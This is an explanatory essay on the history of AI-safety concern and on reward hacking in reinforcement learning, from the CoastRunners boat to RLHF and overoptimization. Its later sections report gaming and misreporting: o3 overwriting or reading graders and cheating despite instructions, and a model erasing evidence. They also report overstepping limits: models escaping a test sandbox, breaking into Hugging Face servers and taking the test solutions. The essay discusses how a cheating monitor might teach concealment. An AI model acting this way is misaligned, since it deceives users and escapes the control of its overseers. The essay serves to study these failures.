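AlphaGo cannot have started the rise in concern, because Bostrom's book, Musk's and Hawking's warnings, the open letter, the first large grants and the founding of OpenAI all came before it. The Atari player is a more plausible cause, because DeepMind published it seven months before the book. But Bostrom had been making his argument since 2003, and the DeepMind founders who wanted an ethics board were worried before they had any agents to show.

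Concern about AI safety also influenced the development of RL. DeepMind existed partly because Legg believed that AGI was coming and that somebody should make it safe. DeepMind's progress alarmed Musk, who helped fund OpenAI. OpenAI then trained its own RL agents and treated AlphaGo as proof that the method worked. Legg had foreseen something like this in 2011, when he said that more awareness of the risk could be a "double edged sword", because companies or governments that secretly panicked might start an arms race.

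The account based on a funded community explains best where the ideas came from, but it explains less well why concern rose when it did. MIRI had existed since 2000, and Omohundro and Yudkowsky had published most of the argument by 2008, without much effect on the wider world. The community's message was much the same in 2014, but by then AI was visibly improving and there was a readable book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the book had come out in 2004, when AI could barely tell a cat from a dog, it would probably have found fewer readers.

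RL therefore played a limited part in the first rise in concern. It convinced some insiders that AGI was closer. Legg told Patel that AlphaGo "changed some people's minds", but he was discussing how DeepMind had sped up AI research, and he mentioned ImageNet alongside it as an influence on investment. RL also gave the new field something to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared three months after AlphaGo's match with Lee, recast the old worries as problems that could arise in existing machines.

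### The chatbot surge of 2023

The next rise was much bigger and had a different trigger, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 62% of Americans were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but the fact that it commissioned such a poll at all suggests how much concern had grown since 2013.

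Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, also changed their minds. They had dismissed Legg's forecast of an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, but in 2023 they said human-level AI might arrive in five to 20 years. Hinton's reasons have little to do with RL. He said he had been impressed that language models could explain why a joke was funny, and that copies of a digital network could share what each had learned, which brains cannot do.

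OpenAI had used RLHF to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, so without RL the product might not have been good enough to attract much attention. But few of the people it alarmed knew or cared about that. They were reacting to a machine that could write an essay and pass a law exam. General progress in AI therefore explains the concern of 2023 far better than the idea that people worried because they had watched agents pursue a score.

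The year was also a fair test of the community's influence. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had put a great deal of money into causes linked to AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt in November, the month of ChatGPT's release. Concern then rose faster than ever, which suggests that it did not depend mainly on that kind of money. The community still influenced how the concern was expressed, since its charities drafted both public statements and knew whom to ask for signatures.

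Chatbots spread concern about AI while weakening part of the original argument for it. In the same year that much of the public began to worry, Legg, one of the first people to do so, sounded fairly hopeful. He told TIME that work since the early days had dealt with several of the difficulties the first writers foresaw, such as getting an AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not adjusted their views. He gave researchers a 70% chance of solving the technical safety problem by 2028.

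### Agents and alarm in 2025 and 2026

Concern rose again after companies began to use RL at scale to train reasoning models. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists agreed that it could be done safely. California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models before the end of the year. In 2026 AI agents misbehaved in real systems, which gave the public a more concrete reason to worry.

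This time people did name RL as a reason for concern. Yudkowsky and Soares cited the reasoning model o1 as a machine that behaves as if it wants to succeed. In a security test, o1 found that the server it was supposed to break into had not started, and it looked for another way to reach the goal. They argued that training a system to solve hard problems rewards this kind of persistence. Their argument is much closer to the paperclip story than the concerns people raised about ChatGPT in 2023.

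The book does not show how much of the new alarm RL caused, because its authors had reached their conclusion long before o1 and would have been worried anyway. RL has also been one of the main ways of making AI more capable since late 2024, so anyone alarmed by better AI in 2026 was alarmed partly by what RL had produced. Separating the effect of RL from the effect of AI improving in general would require a period in which models improved quickly without RL. The closest example is the run-up to 2023, when models improved mostly through larger-scale pretraining, and concern rose then too.

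Academic interest had also been growing before the reasoning models came out. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 (roughly 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300). Researchers must have written many of the 2025 papers before o1 or within a few months of it, so the return of RL can explain only part of the increase.

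### What AI researchers think

Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary AI researchers believed than newspapers and open letters, which show who spoke up. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known series in 2016, 2022 and 2023, writing to people who had published at major machine-learning conferences. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

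The survey also included an argument by Stuart Russell that closely resembles the paperclip story. A system that optimises an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value, which can be disastrous if people care about what was left out. Respondents said how important they thought this problem was.

| Survey | Researchers who responded | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Society should give safety research higher priority | Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in the field |
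| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 48% | 39% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% | 58% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% | 54% |

Support for safety research grew a lot between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and hardly changed in the year when public alarm rose sharply. So chatbots were not the main cause of the increase among researchers. The increase came in the years after AlphaGo, when safety research was also becoming a normal academic subject and language models were improving quickly, so several explanations remain possible. The median probability researchers gave for disaster stayed at 5%. Their views may have been stable, or 5% may just be a convenient number for people who think disaster is unlikely but do not want to rule it out.

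Only about one in five or six of the people contacted took part, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Answers also varied with how the question described the outcome. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Grace's surveys do not show why researchers disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out by asking 1,090 people, most of them authors of conference papers, how far they agreed with nine statements. The 111 who replied included academics, engineers in industry and a small group of safety researchers. Some of the results were:

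- 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".
- 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.
- 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
- 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".
- 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives".
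- 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks. People who expected AI to behave like an agent, with drives of its own, tended to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. This somewhat supports the idea that agents matter to the debate, because whether AI will have goals is one of the things the two groups disagree about. But Field did not ask whether RL had influenced anyone's answer, and a person can expect AI to become an agent without having seen an RL system.

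Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the theory of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help, and it might, but people who find the concern silly have little reason to read about it, so their lack of interest may come before their lack of knowledge. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme, so the comparison between professions is only suggestive.

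### Too early, or mistaken about intelligence

Two statements in Field's survey match well-known objections from the years of the first rise. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Bostrom similarly told The Guardian in 2017 that it was better to study the problem early than to leave everything to "the night before the exam".

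These replies are convincing only if safety work can usefully start early. Ng could have answered that nobody in 2015 knew what kind of machine to make safe. Legg had said something close to this in 2011, when he called it a chicken and egg problem. But Ng's comparison is weaker now, because AGI no longer looks as remote as overpopulation on Mars.

In November 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that AI was a tool, not a threat. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, because people were confusing real but narrow advances with the much harder task of building a machine with a will of its own. His timescale now looks much too long, but his point about will is harder to judge. Russell's coffee-fetching robot could disable a person without malice, so Brooks was partly answering a claim that Bostrom had not made.

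Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, went further in 2019 and questioned whether the paperclip machine makes sense. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted its solution. In her view, intelligence is harder to separate from goals, values and social understanding than proponents of the argument assume. The orthogonality thesis counters her objection, but only as a claim about which machines are possible, so she may still be right about the machines people are likely to build.

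### A distraction from present harms

Researchers in AI ethics, who study such things as biased algorithms, surveillance and the treatment of workers, have a different complaint, which is that work on an unlikely future catastrophe takes limited talent, money and attention away from harms that are already happening. These harms often fall on people with little power, who in their view must wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the possible catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument.

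Silva and Oduro quote two common replies. Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both replies compare the size of the harms but not how likely they are or how much anyone can do about them. An ethics researcher who thinks that extinction is very unlikely, or that present safety research does little to prevent it, has no reason to accept the ranking.

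The distraction argument also has a gap, since it assumes that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but it did not make them less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments provide good evidence about public opinion but little about grants, jobs or legislators' time, where one priority can more easily displace another.

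Gebru and Torres make the sharpest criticism of the field's origins, connecting them to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement through transhumanism and a shared interest in ranking people by intelligence. They also see a religious pattern in the field's view that superintelligence will bring either paradise or apocalypse, and argue that fear of the apocalypse has driven people to try to build the technology before others do. OpenAI's early emails are consistent with that last point.

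Gebru and Torres are plainly right about some of the history. The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximiser is on a mailing list for Extropians, one of the movements they name. But an argument with disreputable origins can still be correct, and this one has other origins too. Wiener gave his warning in 1960 independently of transhumanists, and Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers outside the community when they changed their minds. The history matters more in deciding who should set the field's priorities, because a small group with similar backgrounds may overlook harms that its members never face.

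Silva and Oduro looked for that kind of blind spot in the conference papers they studied. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. The method partly explains this contrast, because each paper had to go into a single class and the definition of ethics research included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have counted as ethics whoever wrote it. It is harder to explain in this way why only three of the 254 papers focused on race, across all classes, described racial harm in terms of safety.

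Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps, so the connection depends on a small number of people. The division is less stark than these figures suggest, because among authors with at least two papers, about half had used the vocabulary of both fields, according to the study's sorting keywords.

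They also describe a complaint in the other direction, that engineers find it hard to act on calls for justice or inclusion that do not say what to change in a model or its training. RL may have widened this gap, because an engineer can reproduce a badly chosen reward and try to fix it in an afternoon, but cannot do the same with an unjust institution.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to remove the boundary and count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, whether the harm is a biased hiring program or a machine that escapes control. They would judge each project on its merits. This would at least stop people from dismissing a problem because it belongs to the other camp. But a funder with a fixed budget would still have to decide how to weigh a certain harm to thousands of people against a small and disputed chance of harm to everyone.

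## Reward that measures the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. A game's score stands in for playing well, and a passed test stands in for working software. Philosophers had long worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal. Because an RL system's reward can differ from what its designer wants, engineers could reproduce this problem in working systems, film it and try to fix it.

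### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race.

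The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It steered in a large circle and timed each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a boat that races properly hits 40 targets in two minutes, at one point each, and then the race is over. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every eight seconds, or 45 in the same two minutes. If later points count as much as earlier ones, circling has the higher return. A 10-point bonus for finishing would bring a proper race up to 50, which is enough if play stops after two minutes. If the boat can keep going for four minutes, circling earns 90.

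In an article for DeepMind (2020), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues explain the circling as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can also change which policy is best unless the small rewards are potential-based. With potential-based rewards, the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards the agent for the change in value, so a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing overall. This would have stopped the boat circling in the lagoon, but it would not help a designer who has chosen the wrong final goal. Krakovna and her colleagues warn that the final goal can also be hard to describe accurately.

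### The worry without superintelligence

Six months before the post on the boat, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had set out a research programme for failures of this kind. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and they illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

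- **Negative side effects.** A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that is in the way. Designers can penalise broken vases, but they cannot list everything that the robot should leave alone.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. One rewarded for cleaning up messes might make some.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and people do not have time to check every decision.
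- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The first two items already contain most of the paperclip story. The objective leaves something out, and a competent machine sacrifices whatever is missing, though in this example the owner loses only a vase. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so invites imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work on similar questions as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning.

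This mattered to working researchers because they could work on the problems without first deciding whether superintelligence was coming. The paper also proposed experiments they could run on existing systems. In one, an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to spare them, and the layout changes each time so that the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

Amodei and colleagues argued that mistakes in reward design have common causes, rather than simply reflecting poor designers. A cleaning robot's camera shows only part of the office, so its reward has to be based on incomplete information. Large programs contain bugs. A measure can also stop working once a system tries to increase it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that uses more bleach may usually be cleaning more, but one rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.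 They also listed tampering with the reward channel.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes the weaknesses of the obvious remedies. Capping the reward does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. Penalising every change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing it too. Designers could plant a tempting loophole as a trip wire and watch whether the agent used it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

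The restatement left out the machine's ability to outwit the people testing it, which had made the original argument frightening. A method that stops a simple robot from breaking vases may fail with a machine that has this ability. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI improved, which is plausible, but their experiments could not test this.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small test environments. Two standard RL algorithms learned to get the visible reward quite well but failed the tests of what the designers wanted. The paper calls this failure expected, since the algorithms had no means of dealing with such problems. Agents predictably ignore what their reward doesn't measure, so the tests were useful mainly for comparing new methods.

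### A formal definition

In 2016 researchers could recognise reward hacking but had no precise definition of it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is the reward that the agent actually receives. Let J(A) be the average return of policy A. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

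J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B), but J_true(A) < J_true(B)

Moving from B to A then looks like progress according to the proxy but makes things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although it is worth 1 to the owner instead of 2. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers, so leaving something out of the proxy can be harmless.

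That reassurance no longer holds if the robot can also act at random. If it cleans only the attic, on half of all days, it averages 0.5 by both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it averages 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher by the proxy but lower by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agent can adopt any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

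So almost every practical reward is hackable, but this is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem shows only that some change in policy would raise the proxy and do harm, not that training will find it. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which a policy scores badly on the proxy but does a lot of good. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would be one, though Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on such a solution. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict.

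*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a good definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should say how bad the result must be to count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the looser definition as a formula. Take a reference policy, such as a model's behaviour before RL, and a proxy that is correlated with the true reward for that policy. The proxy is hackable if

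J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

The boat is a good example of this. Among ordinary players, those who travel further round the course probably hit more targets, so the score is a reasonable proxy. But the policy that scores highest is worse at racing than those players. This version is closer to what engineers mean by reward hacking, and a designer has some hope of meeting it.

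### From anecdotes to measurements

By 2022 researchers had many anecdotes of systems exploiting loopholes in their goals, many of them in an extensive list published by Krakovna and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues retell some of them. In one, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the system that issued its reward. In another, an evolutionary program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Such lists show that many kinds of search find loopholes, but not how often, because people record the startling failures and not the many runs in which nothing odd happens.

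Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied the problem more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. To see whether more capable agents behaved worse, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

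The clearest example involves cars joining a highway. The aim was to keep journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Suppose 19 cars can travel at 30 metres per second if nobody joins them, and letting in one more car slows all 20 to 28. Stopping the extra car instead raises the average across all 20 to 28.5, even though that car never reaches its destination. Small networks learned to let the car merge, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp.

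The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues concluded that reward hacking will likely become more common as AI improves unless developers take countermeasures.

The researchers made these rewards faulty on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Better agents did not always do worse. In the Atari game, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting also tended to get better scores. One of the five failures, in the COVID task, is debatable. The faulty reward left out the true reward's penalty for politically unpopular measures. The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, and this counts as a failure only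 because of that penalty.

### Learning the reward from people

Designers who cannot write down what they want may still recognise it when they see it. OpenAI suggested in its post on the boat that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to learn the whole reward from such feedback, a method now known as RLHF.

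*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, and Amodei and Shane Legg were among the researchers. It cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to explain why the work mattered. The researchers hoped that powerful RL systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals", and the paperclip maximiser lacks such values. RLHF therefore came in part from concern about AI safety.

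The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment. An RL algorithm trains it to get more reward, but the reward comes from a second neural network, the reward predictor.
2. The system selects pairs of short video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
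3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the answers so far.

The predictor never receives a score from anyone, so the method has to infer scores from comparisons. It adds up the predicted rewards over each clip to get two totals, R₁ and R₂, and treats them as a forecast:

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted rewards for clips 1 and 2 total 2 and 1, the forecast is a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. If the person then chooses clip 2, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Chess ratings are similar, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few mistakes would not distort the reward. They trained several predictors and mostly asked people about clips on which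 the predictors disagreed, although this made the results worse on some tasks.

On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched RL with the true reward. The researchers collected 5,500 answers for each of the seven Atari games that DeepMind had used in 2013. The agents improved substantially on most of the games, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the score because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

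The most persuasive result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips repeatedly from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train an agent.

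They also found that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they collected all the feedback at the start, the predictor learned only part of what mattered. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played very long rallies. A learned reward can be hacked just as a written one can, but it has the advantage that people can correct it during training when they notice a problem.

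### A research programme becomes a product

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a general approach to alignment in which a reward model learns from a user what to achieve, and an RL agent then learns how to achieve it. If the reward model captured the user's intentions well enough, side effects, resistance to shutdown and other undesirable incentives would all disappear, because the reward would penalise them.

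The programme rests on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues gave the example of a scientific paper, which takes more skill to write than to review.

Researchers proposed recursive reward modelling for results too complex for people to judge unaided. In this method, people use one trained agent to help them evaluate the next. Someone training an agent to write fantasy novels could not read every draft, but other agents could summarise the plot, check the spelling and assess the characters. Each of those jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people could train the helpers first. It was unclear whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow from one stage to the next.

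Leike and colleagues stressed that success was not guaranteed. They thought hacking of the reward model was "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", and gave an example. Researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. The score the model gave the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. The assumption about judging also looks weakest where it matters most. Reviewers miss errors even when authors are honest, and an agent trained to pass review would be rewarded for any error that reviewers tend to miss.

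Others soon applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to general requests. They were a team at OpenAI that included Christiano and Leike, and they started from GPT-3, a large pretrained model. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

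1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. RL trained the language model to score well with the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts and no further human ratings.

The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. When the two were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the information given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly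 their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Researchers had developed one of these methods partly to keep powerful agents from pursuing the wrong goal. Within about five years, it had helped create ChatGPT, which made much of the public worry about AI.

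### Too much optimisation

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that learning a reward function from human feedback avoids the most obvious errors but does not end reward hacking. Language models often produced text that the reward model rated very highly but people rated badly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

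Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a substitute for people and treated its judgements as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one. They used both RL and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest score.

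In both cases the true score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small reward model kept going up. Let d be a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The true score followed these curves:

best-of-n: score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α (alpha) describes how much the first bit of optimisation helps, and β (beta) how quickly further optimisation erodes that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score with best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

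Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. Making the language model larger did not bring it on sooner, which counts against the idea that more capable systems always hack more. But the experiment compared only two sizes of language model, and capable models may cheat in ways that do not show up in short written answers.

The practical advice is to stop in time, as DeepSeek did with the preference-based rewards for R1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can go with a given amount of data. They found that

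gain in true score is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of K and log M)

Once the amount of optimisation, d², exceeds about the natural log of the number of human comparisons, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks reward hacking. Increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises that log from 10.3 to 12.6, and the achievable gain by only about 11%.

Aouad and colleagues proved that no method can beat this limit in their mathematical model, where learning about one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real answers resemble one another, so the proof does not apply to them directly. But the formula closely fitted the results of experiments with real language models, in which a large reward model judged up to 300,000 comparisons. If the formula holds more widely, developers cannot expect to solve the problem just by hiring more people to compare answers.

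### Models that know they are cheating

The reasoning models of 2024 and later learn largely from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This removes the fallible reward model, but the model being trained can still exploit the tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how such models behaved when given programming and research tasks.

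In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run as fast as possible. It searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that instead of writing a fast program. It also disabled a function the grader needed to measure time properly, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, it replaced the grader with code that always gave a perfect score.

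o3's rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs across a large set of software tasks called HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the AI research tasks in another set, RE-Bench, and on one of them o3 eventually cheated in every run. This may be because models could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. METR thinks it may have missed many cases. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a separate test of five models, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

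METR contrasts o3 with the boat, whose network had no concept of a race and so could not recognise that it was doing anything wrong. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. On the one task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR thought the model might have recognised that story as artificial. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though people were paid more for better scores.

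METR's scores had no effect on o3's training, so o3 was not, strictly speaking, hacking a reward in these tests. According to METR, o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned reward, and continued to cheat on similar tasks. METR judged the cheating fairly harmless in itself, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

That openness complicates the most natural remedy, having a second model monitor for cheating and penalising whatever it finds. The penalties would discourage cheating that the monitor can detect, but might also teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then fix the scoring program. This takes more work and never quite ends, but it doesn't reward the model for hiding its cheating.

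The problem persisted in 2026. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR found that an agent from Anthropic had cheated on a task after being told not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model had ignored an instruction to use certain software and added code to erase the evidence. METR's researchers did not think this was cause for alarm yet, partly because they doubted the models could hide serious misconduct on a large scale.

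A more serious case came from an OpenAI test in which two models had to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models looked for a way out of the isolated test environment instead of solving the problems. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and accessed the test's solutions there.

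Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the whole subject and propose a common explanation. People care about many things at once, and training compresses them into a single score. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can therefore earn the same reward, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. They sort the results into four levels:

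| What the model exploits | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Surface features | Longer or more flattering answers |
| Missing checks on reasoning | A correct answer with made-up working |
| The judge | Mistakes that a reward model tends to overlook |
| The environment | Rewriting the tests |

Wang and colleagues expect models to move down this list as they become more capable, and the change from wordy chatbots to o3 altering its graders fits that expectation. Their explanation organises known cases better than it predicts new ones, because they give no way to measure how much a particular reward leaves out. They also call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of this compression, but METR's rate of 0.7% on HCAST suggests that it can still be rare in practice, even with a far from perfect reward.

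### Paperclip maximisers or ordinary bugs

Like a paperclip maximiser, the boat failed because it was good at pursuing its objective. A worse agent would never have learned to time its laps. But unlike the maximiser, the boat could not leave the game, gather resources or prevent anyone from retraining it, and people who watched it play could see at once that something was wrong.

Reward hacking differs from an ordinary bug in ways that justify treating it as a research problem of its own, even when each case has a simple fix. The boat did what its programmer wrote instead of what the programmer meant, as any faulty program does. But a bug in a scoring program can go unnoticed for years if nobody triggers it, whereas RL tries huge numbers of actions and strengthens any that exploit the bug. Improving the system can also make the failure worse, as it did on Pan and colleagues' highway, and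 fixing one loophole may just lead the next training run to another.

o3 is closer to the paperclip maximiser than the boat is, because it could tell that its plan was not what the user wanted and carried it out anyway. Bostrom's machine would likewise understand its makers' wishes without sharing them. But o3 cheated to get out of difficult work, and once it had a perfect score it had nothing more to do. A paperclip maximiser is never finished.

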